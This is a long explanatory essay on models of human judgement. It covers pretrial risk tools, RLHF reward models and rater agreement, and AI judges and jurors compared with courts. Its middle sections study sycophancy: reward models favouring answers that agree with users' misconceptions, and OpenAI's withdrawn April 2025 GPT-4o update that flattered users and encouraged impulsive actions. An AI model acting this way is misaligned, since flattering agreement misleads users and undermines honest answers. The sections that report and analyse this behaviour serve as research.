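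New York City's Criminal Justice Agency uses its own tool to estimate whether a defendant will return to court. Hell Gate's *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention* reports a study by the Data Collaborative for Justice, which found that judges often depart from the tool's recommendations, and more often for Black and Hispanic defendants. In violent felony cases where the tool recommended release, judges set bail for Black people at a rate 51% higher than for white people. Giving judges a score does not by itself remove the disparity, though the defendants may also have differed in ways that the tool misses.

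A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives reason to doubt that risk scores help judges in some courts. The judge received a risk score only in randomly chosen cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that the recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that decisions based on the score alone would have been less accurate than the judge's. The score was much simpler than the New York model. It adds up points for a few facts, such as age and previous convictions, so it may miss more of what a judge can see. The trial shows that an outcome model will not always beat a judge, though it does not refute the New York simulation.

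New York has also changed the decision that judges make. State reforms in 2019 ended money bail and pretrial detention for most defendants, so judges now choose mainly between release without conditions and release under supervision. Rambachan and Ludwig caution that their results come from the earlier system and may not apply to the new one. A model trained on the old records would have learned from defendants released under the old rules, often after paying bail. The city would need new outcomes before it could trust the model's scores. With fewer people in jail, it would now have outcomes for many defendants who would previously have been detained and whose behaviour on release would have been unknown.

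## Models trained on people's ratings of AI answers

Courts record whether a defendant turned up, but for most questions that people ask a chatbot, nobody records whether the answer was good. Developers therefore train language models partly on people's opinions of the answers, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers use a model of human judgement to train another model rather than to decide cases. The trained model then writes millions of answers that no rater sees.

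### From comparisons to a reward model

Raters read a question with two answers and choose the better one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA collected more than 40,000 such comparisons from over 6,400 people. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-step scale and gave a short written reason. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge answers about science and work experience to judge computer code.

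A neural network called a reward model then learns to give every answer a score, r, so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4. From this gap of 0.8, the reward model predicts that 69% of raters will prefer A. If the next rater chooses A, training widens the gap a little. If the rater chooses B, training narrows it by about twice as much, because the reward model had given that choice a probability of only 31%. These adjustments balance when the prediction equals the true share of raters who prefer A. If that share is 70%, the gap settles at ln(70/30), or about 0.85.

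In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model.

### How often raters agree

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), two raters agreed on which of two summaries was better 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had guessed. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the raters whose choices trained the model agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and those in a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time.

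Agreement is no higher in some recent studies that use experts. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI asked professionals to compare pieces of work from their own occupation. The professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time, and a model trained to grade like them agreed with them 66% of the time. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed on 71.4%, and a model trained on their choices picked the report the experts preferred in 65.7% of new pairs. Results also depend on the subject and the reward model. In *DualEval* (2026), which left out ties, a proprietary reward model picked the answer people preferred in 72–88% of pairs across subjects, while a public one did so in 57–71%.

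A model trained on raters' choices can agree with a rater more often than two raters agree with each other, although the study of research reports treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper limit for any such model. Suppose 80% of raters prefer the same answer in every pair. Two raters agree when both are in the majority or both in the minority, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A model that always picks the more popular answer agrees with a randomly chosen rater 80% of the time. It does better than a second rater because it never picks the less popular answer.

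By the same calculation, a perfect model of the experts would match an individual expert on about 83% of pairs if the experts disagreed equally often on every pair. The limit falls to 71.4% only if the experts are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. The trained model's 65.7% was below both figures.

Real ratings show the benefit of removing noise. In the 2020 summary study, taking the most common of three raters' choices raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. However, some published comparisons exaggerate the benefit. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that, when judging which argument was more persuasive, a language model agreed with the majority of human judges 72% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 56% of the time. These figures are not comparable, because a majority vote contains less noise than one person's choice. *Designing a Robust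 LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) gives the same caution about a similar result of its own. A fairer test would also score individual people against the majority of the others.

Developers can also remove disagreement before training. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar ratings of each pair and discarded the pair if even those differed widely. Agreement in the published data is 0.89, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 0.27 and 0.39 for two other collections. Some of the difference must come from discarding the ratings that disagreed, and a discarded rating may have come from the only rater who noticed a mistake. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions can bias all raters in the same direction, and checks based on agreement do not remove that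 bias.

### Raters' preference for agreement

Raters may share a preference for confident answers, long answers, or answers that agree with the user. Agreement is the easiest of these to test, because a researcher can put a mistake in the question and see whether the model corrects it. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree when it shouldn't "sycophancy".

The main early experiments come from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used a language model to describe how the answers in 15,000 pairs differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a regression to predict which answer in each pair crowdworkers had preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by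 more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

In another experiment, a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions and asked for a comment. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. The test was severe because the researchers had generated 4,096 agreeing answers and used a reward model to select the most appealing.

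Because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI grader judge both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They applied it to three collections of human ratings, including HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had used. The figures below are the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

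| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rated the answers | Crowdworkers, asked to choose as if the request were their own | Users of a public website | People recruited in five countries |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, raters only weakly prefer answers that agree with the user, and much of that preference is appropriate because the user was right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters clearly favoured answers that endorsed invalid moral claims. Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured answers that did not, so this error depends on who does the rating and how the task is set up.

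The person who asks a question may be a poor judge of the answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the question and rates the answers, because a rater who holds a misconception will prefer an answer that repeats it. The Chatbot Arena figure fits this conjecture, but it isn't proof, because the three collections also differ in many other ways.

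### Why hard training enlarges a small bias

Shapira and colleagues also show how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the language model. In the idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Here r is the answer's score, and β measures how strongly training favours high scores.

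Suppose, using invented figures, that a language model originally agrees with a user's mistake in 20% of its answers, and that 55% of raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction. The reward model then scores agreeing answers higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2, and each one-unit increase in β multiplies the odds of agreement by 55/45.

| β | Answers that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% |
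| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

Although the raters were almost evenly divided, hard training makes the model agree nearly every time, much as a low temperature made the chess programs always play the most popular move. Training does not amplify noise in this way. If half the raters prefer agreement and half prefer correction equally strongly, the two answers get the same score and the model still agrees 20% of the time. If 55% of raters prefer the correction, harder training makes agreement rarer.

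To test this, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on the questions where agreement scored higher, and rarer on the others.

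Sharma and colleagues also found mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but selecting the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model reduced two kinds. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so the reward model cannot be the only cause.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the invented example, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the raters' bias and keep agreement at 20% however hard the model is trained. But applying the penalty requires knowing which beliefs are false, and the raters' choices do not provide that information.

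### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because of sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update over 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

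The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment and published no measurements that separate the effects of the changes. The explanation is plausible because users rate answers to their own questions and may prefer answers that agree with them.

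Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its standard evaluations also looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' positive response, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The user trial could not have settled the matter, because it measured success by much the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had warned that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people who trained it, since a good result shows only that the model fits those people's ratings. Users may also be unable to see the problem. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews research in which participants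 trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases and will block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good. Sycophancy now varies widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models from several companies messages designed to invite inappropriate agreement, and the rate of such agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%. Sycophancy is therefore largely avoidable on this test, though the figures do not show which training methods avoid it. Adding a short user profile before the message raised the rate by seven percentage points on average.

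### Choosing whose ratings count

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawal, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. An ordinary reward model has the same difficulty because it gives each answer one score, however much the raters differ. *Diverging Preferences* found that raters' preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs of answers in one of the collections it examined.

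*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) proposed modelling each rater separately and letting the system's user decide whose views count. The dataset contained 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), with five ratings per comment. When the researchers reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, two raters of the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time.

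Their network predicts how each of these people would rate a new comment, using the text, the person's earlier ratings and facts such as gender, race and political affiliation. A website's moderator might ask for a jury of six women and six men. The system draws 100 such juries from the raters, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and returns the median of the 100 averages. The moderator decides whose ratings count by choosing the jury's makeup, whereas Google's retinal network, which also had separate outputs for individual doctors, weighted those outputs by how well they predicted colleagues' grades.

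The predictions for individual raters were off by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for everyone. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version that used raters' groups but not their individual identities had an error of 0.81, so much of the improvement came from learning how individuals differ from others in their group.

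Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators from Reddit and Discord to design juries. The 16 juries the researchers could analyse had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool of raters, and using these juries changed about 14% of the standard model's decisions. Most of the changed decisions were about comments that divided people more than usual. Nobody can check whether the new decisions were more accurate, because no later event shows whether a comment was toxic.

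Choosing the jury is therefore political. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a company could leave out a group that its decisions affect, and that a jury of racists would produce a racist model. A company might also blame the jury for decisions that are the company's own responsibility. In an American court, by contrast, the two sides argue over who sits on the jury.

The objection is right, but it applies equally to ordinary training. The raters for a standard model are in effect its jury. In this case that jury was 74% White, and whoever recruited the raters didn't have to defend the choice. Jury learning makes the choice visible, and Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the jury's composition so that people can challenge it, but jury learning still needs a fair procedure for deciding who chooses the jury.

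### AI raters

Human ratings are slow and expensive. Each expert comparison in *GDPval*, for example, took more than an hour. Developers increasingly have language models do the rating instead, which saves time and money, but whether the models rate as well as people depends heavily on the task.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on 20 rating tasks by replacing one of the three human ratings on a panel with the model's. A model passed if the researchers could be confident that this raised disagreement on the panel by no more than a tenth. Models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations of model and task with a standard prompt, and in 47% with each model's best prompt. In one dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the panel's agreement from 0.28 to 0.33. On a task about persuasion, every model lowered agreement,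 from 0.31 to 0.18 or less.

Higher agreement may mean that the AI rater makes fewer random errors than a person. It may also mean that the AI shares a bias with most people on the panel. Omar and colleagues call shared bias a limitation of every test that relies on human ratings. Their simulations also show that an AI can pass by following the majority group of raters while ignoring a minority.

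In *TaP* (2025), AI raters of chatbot answers agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people. But AI raters can all be wrong in the same direction. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven models marked student projects, and each gave lower marks on average than the teaching assistants, by between 6 and 48 points out of 100. The teaching assistants may have been generous, and the models did not see reports of what happened when the students' code ran. In RLHF, only the gap between two answers' scores matters, so harshness would do little damage if it lowered both scores equally. A preference for answers that agree with the user does affect the gap, by favouring one answer.

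The instructions given to an AI rater can introduce such a preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony included rewarding answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small language model with 20 sets of criteria that emphasised a value and 20 that emphasised its opposite.

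As expected from the amplification argument, the gap grew with training. After 10 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 0.3 percentage points more common under the criteria that emphasised the value. After 1,000 steps it was 3 points more common (39.9% against 36.9%), and for supportiveness the gap was 6 points. But the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to cause trouble, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

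*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that AI labelling guided by people matched a trusted set of human labels better than either AI or people working alone. This approach reduces the cost and some of the noise, but the trusted labels are also human preferences, so matching them cannot reveal their errors.

### Tests and proof checkers

Some answers can be checked without asking anyone's opinion. Developers can run tests on a program or use proof-checking software on a mathematical proof. They can then use the result as the reward, instead of a score from a model trained on people's ratings, so a wrong proof earns no reward for being polite, confident or long. Shapira and colleagues note that if such a reward still favours bad answers, the check was specified badly.

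Specifications can be faulty. A program may pass every test and fail on a case the tests left out, and a valid proof may prove a slightly different statement from the one the user had in mind. Tests also cover only part of what people want from code. Wang and colleagues asked raters to judge whether programs had enough comments and followed the usual style, neither of which affects whether the code works.

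For other kinds of work, developers can check answers against a list of specific requirements instead of asking which answer is better. *MKA* (2026), a test of AI systems on professional tasks, checks whether a piece of work meets each requirement. Human experts gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time, and an AI rater agreed with them 96.2% of the time. The AI rater sometimes wrongly rejected work that said the right thing in different words. Such high agreement means the requirements are clear, but people still have to decide what belongs on the list.

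Software cannot check the answers to many requests. Wang and colleagues give the example of a request for an engaging story, where people have to judge the creativity, pace and plot. Reward models and AI raters are also less reliable on such open-ended requests. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that these models' scores matched human ratings less well when two answers were close in quality or when people disagreed about them.

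## Predicted verdicts and AI judges

It is very hard to show that an AI system decides cases more accurately than a judge or jury, because verdicts can rarely be checked. Courts hold trials because the two sides dispute the facts, and in most cases no better evidence appears afterwards. By contrast, software can check a proof, and a court can record whether a released defendant turned up.

People use the phrase "AI judge" for three kinds of system that need different tests:

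- A verdict predictor is a model of judgement for courts. It is accurate if it matches what the next court or jury does.
- A general language model can read a case file and write a ruling, although nobody trained it specifically on verdicts. It could be right where the court was wrong.
- An assistive tool finds documents, summarises testimony or drafts passages for a judge, who still decides. Its value depends on how much better or faster the judge works with it.

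*Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026) compared machine-learning models with professional jury consultants at predicting how mock jurors would decide a wrongful-dismissal case. The jurors filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes before deciding the case. Good predictions would be useful to a lawyer choosing a jury even if every juror decided the case wrongly.

### What agreement between judge and jury proves

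The classic evidence on jury accuracy comes from the 1950s, when Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 American judges how they would have decided the criminal cases that juries were deciding in their courtrooms. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) reproduces the results for 3,576 trials.

| | Jury acquitted | Jury convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Judge would have acquitted | 14% | 3% |
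| Judge would have convicted | 19% | 64% |

Judge and jury agreed in 78% of trials. In the other 22%, one of them must have been wrong, so their two error rates add up to at least 22% and average at least 11%. If d is the share of trials in which they disagree and s is the share in which both are wrong, their average error is

d/2 + s.

The survey measures how often judge and jury disagree (d), but not how often both are wrong (s). Their average error would be 11% if they were never wrong together and 31% if they were both wrong in 20% of trials, but the table would be the same in either case.

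The figure of 78% depends on how one counts the 5.5% of trials with hung juries. Kalven and Zeisel treated half of these as acquittals and half as convictions. Counting them all as disagreements gives 75.4%. Leaving them out gives just under 80%, which lowers the minimum average error to about 10%. The judges' answers were also hypothetical, since nobody would go to prison because of them.

Eisenberg and colleagues repeated the study with 318 trials from 2000 and 2001 and found that judge and jury agreed 75% of the time. Agreement ranged from 64% in Washington, DC, to 89% in the county that includes Phoenix. As in the 1950s, judges were more willing to convict than juries, and some of the disagreement seems to have arisen because juries required stronger evidence.

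Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, turned the agreement rates into estimates of accuracy. Suppose that judge and jury are each right with probability p and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.798, the rate in the 1950s trials that ended in a verdict, gives

p = ½(1 + √(2 × 0.798 − 1)) ≈ 0.89.

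For the newer trials, p is 0.87. Spencer considers both figures optimistic, because judge and jury see the same evidence and are exposed to the same local prejudices, so their errors probably overlap. If the overlap had raised agreement by 6.5 percentage points, the 1950s juries would have been right only 84% of the time. The equation also has a second solution, 0.11, which only knowledge from outside the survey rules out, because a judge and jury who were nearly always wrong would agree just as often.

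Spencer also estimated how often juries made each kind of mistake in the newer trials, using the judges' and jurors' ratings of the evidence. In one version of the estimate, 1,000 trials include about 280 defendants who are not guilty, and juries convict 70 of them. The other 720 are guilty, and juries acquit about 100. One conviction in ten is therefore wrong, with a standard error of three percentage points. These figures come from 290 trials that were not a random sample, and Spencer does not apply them to other courts.

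The calculation assumes that judge and jury err independently once the truth and the strength of the evidence are fixed. Spencer acknowledges that strong but misleading evidence violates this assumption. If a lying witness convinces both judge and jury, the method will tend to count the resulting conviction as correct.

A "correct" verdict can also mean either the one that an observer who knew everything would reach or the one that the evidence in court justified. If a thief is tried on weak evidence, a conviction is correct in the first sense and an acquittal in the second.

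Exonerations reveal some of the errors that judge and jury share. DNA tests after trial have shown that juries convicted innocent people, including some sentenced to death. In many of these cases a witness had confidently identified the wrong person. But exonerations cannot provide an error rate for ordinary trials, because DNA helps only if the culprit left traces that somebody kept, and courts do not normally reopen acquittals to see whether the defendant was guilty.

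### What a model trained on verdicts would keep

Suppose a court trained a model on many thousands of verdicts to return the more common verdict for each kind of case. (The percentages here are invented.) In one kind of case, 80% of juries reach the right verdict and the rest go wrong for reasons particular to each jury, such as a domineering foreman, so the model would always be right. In another kind, the only evidence is a stranger's confident identification of the defendant, and 70% of juries convict whether or not the witness is mistaken. The model would convict every time, and an innocent defendant who would have had a 30% chance of acquittal by a jury would have none.

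Correcting this error would require a set of known answers, like the one Epping and colleagues used for cancer ratings. Exonerations are the closest equivalent for courts, but they are few and come from unusual cases.

The court would also have to choose whose verdicts to use. In Kalven and Zeisel's trials, juries convicted about 67% of defendants and judges would have convicted 83%. A model that reproduced the judges' verdicts would convict about 16 more of every 100 defendants than one that reproduced the juries'. Its makers would be setting the standard of proof, perhaps without noticing, when they chose which verdicts to train it on.

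### Language models as appeal judges

A general language model may avoid some of a particular court's habits because it was not trained to copy that court's verdicts. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case came from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Norton and Rapoport, a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, write that the model and the judges received the same packet of facts, briefs and summaries of the law.

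Precedent strongly affected the decisions of GPT-4o and of the law students in the earlier experiment, but sympathy did not. The professional judges showed the opposite pattern. According to Tech.co's *Study*, a news summary, GPT-4o followed the law in over 90% of cases and the students followed precedent in 85%. With only about eight judges for each version of the case, the strength of their reaction to sympathy is uncertain.

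The experiment had no correct verdict. Posner and Saran measured what influenced each decision maker, so whether GPT-4o judged better depends on whether sympathy should influence a judge. They suspect that it judged worse, because it resembled students, whom few people would want as judges. This argument is weak because experienced judges may be better than students for reasons unrelated to sympathy. Leniency towards a likeable defendant could be wisdom or favouritism, and the experiment cannot show which.

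Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy, but it still followed precedent. A language model that can write a sound ruling may therefore be poor at predicting what courts will do.

A second experiment provides better evidence of mistakes by judges. Lawtee's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes how GPT-5 and 61 federal judges each decided a case about a passenger hurt in a car accident while a friend was driving. Versions of the case varied the place of the accident, the sympathy due to each side, and whether the law was a firm rule or a flexible standard. A decision counted as correct if it applied the governing law, and all of GPT-5's did. The University of Chicago Law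 School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the human judges' outcomes were inconsistent and that some judges got the facts or the law wrong. Misreading the facts of a case can't be defended as good judgement. But under a flexible standard more than one result may be defensible, so a perfect score there is weaker evidence of better judgement.

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) report six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions by laypeople, legal professionals and three language models. People balanced the rules against fairness in the particular case. The models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to be fair. Asking them to predict judges' decisions made them somewhat less rigid. The models' decisions also varied far less than people's. Newer models have since replaced the ones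 tested, and may weigh law and fairness differently.

Models that are each consistent can still disagree with one another. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked several models whether a party should break a contract when breaking it would be efficient. On the same cases, one model recommended breaking the contract 3.9% of the time and another 100% of the time. A court system that adopted one of these models would remove the differences between its judges, but every litigant's answer would depend on which model the court had chosen.

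### AI jurors

Trial lawyers can already buy predictions from AI "mock jurors". Nicholas Schweitzer and Jessica Salerno (2025) compared several of these products with people's decisions in two cases. The law firm Holland & Hart quotes their conclusion that the predictions differed widely from the human decisions, from one another and "even within themselves". The products therefore lacked the consistency that is usually a model's advantage over people. The comparison does not show whether they would make good jurors, because it judged them by whether they matched people, who may have been wrong too.

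Harrington and Stillwell, in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, used the same standard in mock trials involving redacted confessions. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini repeatedly failed to reproduce how real jurors read the evidence. Their errors were not random, so averaging many answers from the same model would not correct them.

*LLMs as Simulated Jurors* describes a way to detect some errors without knowing the right verdict. It used 24 versions of a sexual assault trial that differed only in legally irrelevant facts, such as the defendant's race. If such a fact changes the verdicts, there has been an error, whether or not the defendant is guilty. *Can AI Jurors Perform Better than Humans?* puts the number of human jurors at 752, all students. They voted guilty 49% of the time and the language models 21%. The models were more consistent than the students, but NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models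 as Jurors* reports that they showed the same psychological biases. Nobody had trained these models on verdicts, so they presumably picked up the biases from human writing.

The lower conviction rate is harder to interpret because the trial had no correct verdict to check against. The models may have applied the reasonable doubt standard more strictly than the students did, or they may have given too little weight to the alleged victim's testimony.

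A staged trial at the University of North Carolina raised the same difficulty in October 2025. According to the UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025), ChatGPT, Claude and Grok received live testimony as text and deliberated about a Black teenager accused of helping to rob a white schoolmate. ChatGPT leaned towards conviction at first, but all three voted to acquit, because standing nearby and looking menacing did not prove that he intended to take part. Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who designed the trial, had defended the boy in the real case behind it. The judge in that case quickly convicted the boy, and the appeal court upheld the decision.

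The AI jurors may have avoided a prejudiced mistake, or they may have missed something that was plain in the original courtroom. Their trial was also a fictional version of the case, acted out by law students, so the two verdicts were based on different evidence.

### Persuasiveness as the test

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh would deal with the lack of known correct rulings by asking experts which rulings persuade them. *Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) proposes a contest in which a program and ten average human performers each complete ten tasks, and a panel of experts grades the work without knowing who did it. Volokh would consider the program good enough to replace a person if it does at least as well as the average performer. He argues that how it reaches its results should not matter, and that it should be compared with the people a court would really hire, not the best judge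 in the country.

His AI judge would write the best argument for each possible outcome and choose the most persuasive. He reasons that if the panel is persuaded, it has concluded that the result is correct. He would first have a program draft opinions for judges, and would let it decide cases only if judges consistently adopted its drafts.

A 2026 Stanford Law School study came close to running this contest. Toohey (2026), in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*, reports that 16 professors wrote answers to 40 questions about contract law, then graded answers without knowing whether colleagues or AI had written them. Across nearly 3,000 comparisons, they preferred the AI answer 75% of the time. They marked 3.5% of the AI answers and 12% of the professors' answers as potentially misleading or harmful.

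The professors' preferences determined which answers counted as correct. Sarath Sanga, one of the researchers, said that law often has no right answer, which makes expert preference a reasonable standard for explaining contract law. The harm ratings are more informative than the preferences because a grader has to find a fault, not just prefer one answer to another. But the professors could mark only the faults they recognised, and the test covered tutoring, not deciding disputes.

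Persuasiveness is a riskier standard for a judge. Readers of a ruling may not notice that it leaves out an awkward piece of testimony. Choosing the most persuasive of many arguments also favours those that exploit readers' weaknesses, as Sharma and colleagues found with chatbots. Volokh limits the test to questions of law and its application, and says finding facts needs a different one. Most criminal juries mainly find facts.

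### Accuracy by comparison with higher courts

In *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (2025), Michael Hasday, another legal scholar, criticises writers on AI judges for starting by asking whether a cheap system is "accurate enough". American civil procedure normally puts accuracy first and gives up a little of it only to avoid disproportionate cost. Hasday looks for ways to show that an AI judge is more accurate than a person.

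His clearest case is baseball. Human umpires make mistakes on about 8% of the pitches they call, and even opponents of automated umpires concede that the machines are more accurate. But here too, somebody had to decide what counts as correct. Under the written rule, a pitch that just clips the bottom front edge of the strike zone is arguably a strike, but umpires usually call it a ball, as players and fans expect.

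For courts, Hasday suggests testing whether an AI system or the original judge more often matches the decision on appeal. This is better than comparing the system with the judge it would replace, because several appeal judges usually reconsider the legal question. But the test covers only cases that are appealed. Appeal courts also tend to accept the trial court's findings of fact, which favours the original judge, and the test cannot detect a mistake that both courts make. If the North Carolina trial had been included, the AI jurors' acquittal would have counted as an error only because the appeal court upheld the conviction.

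Hasday also argues, from Condorcet's jury theorem, that a system which reproduced the majority view of qualified judges should beat a single judge. The theorem assumes that judges err independently, which is unlikely because they share a legal education and follow the same precedents. The argument works better where the law itself refers to what most people think, for example if a contract term means what ordinary people take it to mean. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren (2026), in *Majoritarian Signals*, argue that a language model's leaning towards common views can be useful evidence in such cases.

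A court that asks a language model what a word ordinarily means has to be sure that the model's answer reflects common usage. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), calls it a mistake to treat ChatGPT or Claude as "a lookup engine for American English", because their makers tune the kind of answers they give. In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein conclude that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen reject the claim that consulting a model makes a ruling more objective, since inferring ordinary meaning still requires discretionary decisions.

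### Objections that accuracy would not answer

Some critics would object to an AI judge even if it made fewer mistakes. Jonathan Sumption, a retired judge of the UK Supreme Court, argues that judging requires empathy and a moral response to people's failings. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* also reports his prediction that people will be less willing to accept a decision against them if a machine makes it. Surveys and trials could test this prediction, and it may not stay true. Kennedy wonders whether people might come to prefer AI as a judge after relying on it for medical advice and companionship for ten years. He still opposes AI jurors in criminal cases, because he thinks people want and need other humans to judge them when their liberty is at stake.

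Eisha Jain, a law professor who discussed the North Carolina trial, pointed out that a jury can acquit a guilty defendant because it thinks the case should never have come to court. This power lets citizens check the government, and she doubted that an AI jury would use it. A test that scored verdicts only against the facts would count every such acquittal as an error.

Another objection, which Posner notes, is that a language model's written reasons may not be what produced its decision. He admits that human judges have the same problem, since their published opinions often don't reflect how they really decided. The remaining difference is that a judge signs the opinion and the public can hold that person responsible for it. Even when a case is so close that the outcome is arbitrary, Posner said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

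Law also changes through the decisions that judges make. Norton says that when precedent forces a bad result on her, she follows it but may criticize the result in a footnote or urge the higher court to reconsider. A model trained to predict rulings would learn the result, but nothing in that training would lead it to object. Posner and Saran count the variety of judges' philosophies as a strength for a similar reason. Disagreement between courts can make a litigant's result depend on which judge hears the case, but it also shows a higher court where the law is unclear. If every court used the same model, these disagreements would disappear without anyone having resolved the legal questions behind them.

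### Delay and cost

Supporters of AI judges reply that slow and expensive courts are unjust too. Someone who would have to spend £3,000 to recover a £2,000 debt gets no judgment, however wise the judge would have been. Volokh expects that a cheap and quick AI judge would make courts fairer and more accessible to poor and middle-class people. Kennedy points out that most American criminal defendants accept a plea bargain and never have a jury trial, so he would compare an AI trial with no trial. Screening for eye disease raised the same issue where specialists were scarce.

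This argument is strongest when stakes are low and both sides agree. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat suggests starting with minor cases and says he would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot" on his own traffic ticket. The argument is weaker in criminal cases. A cheap AI trial might spare innocent people bad plea bargains, but the state could also use it to convict more people quickly. Hiring more judges and defence lawyers would also reduce court delays.

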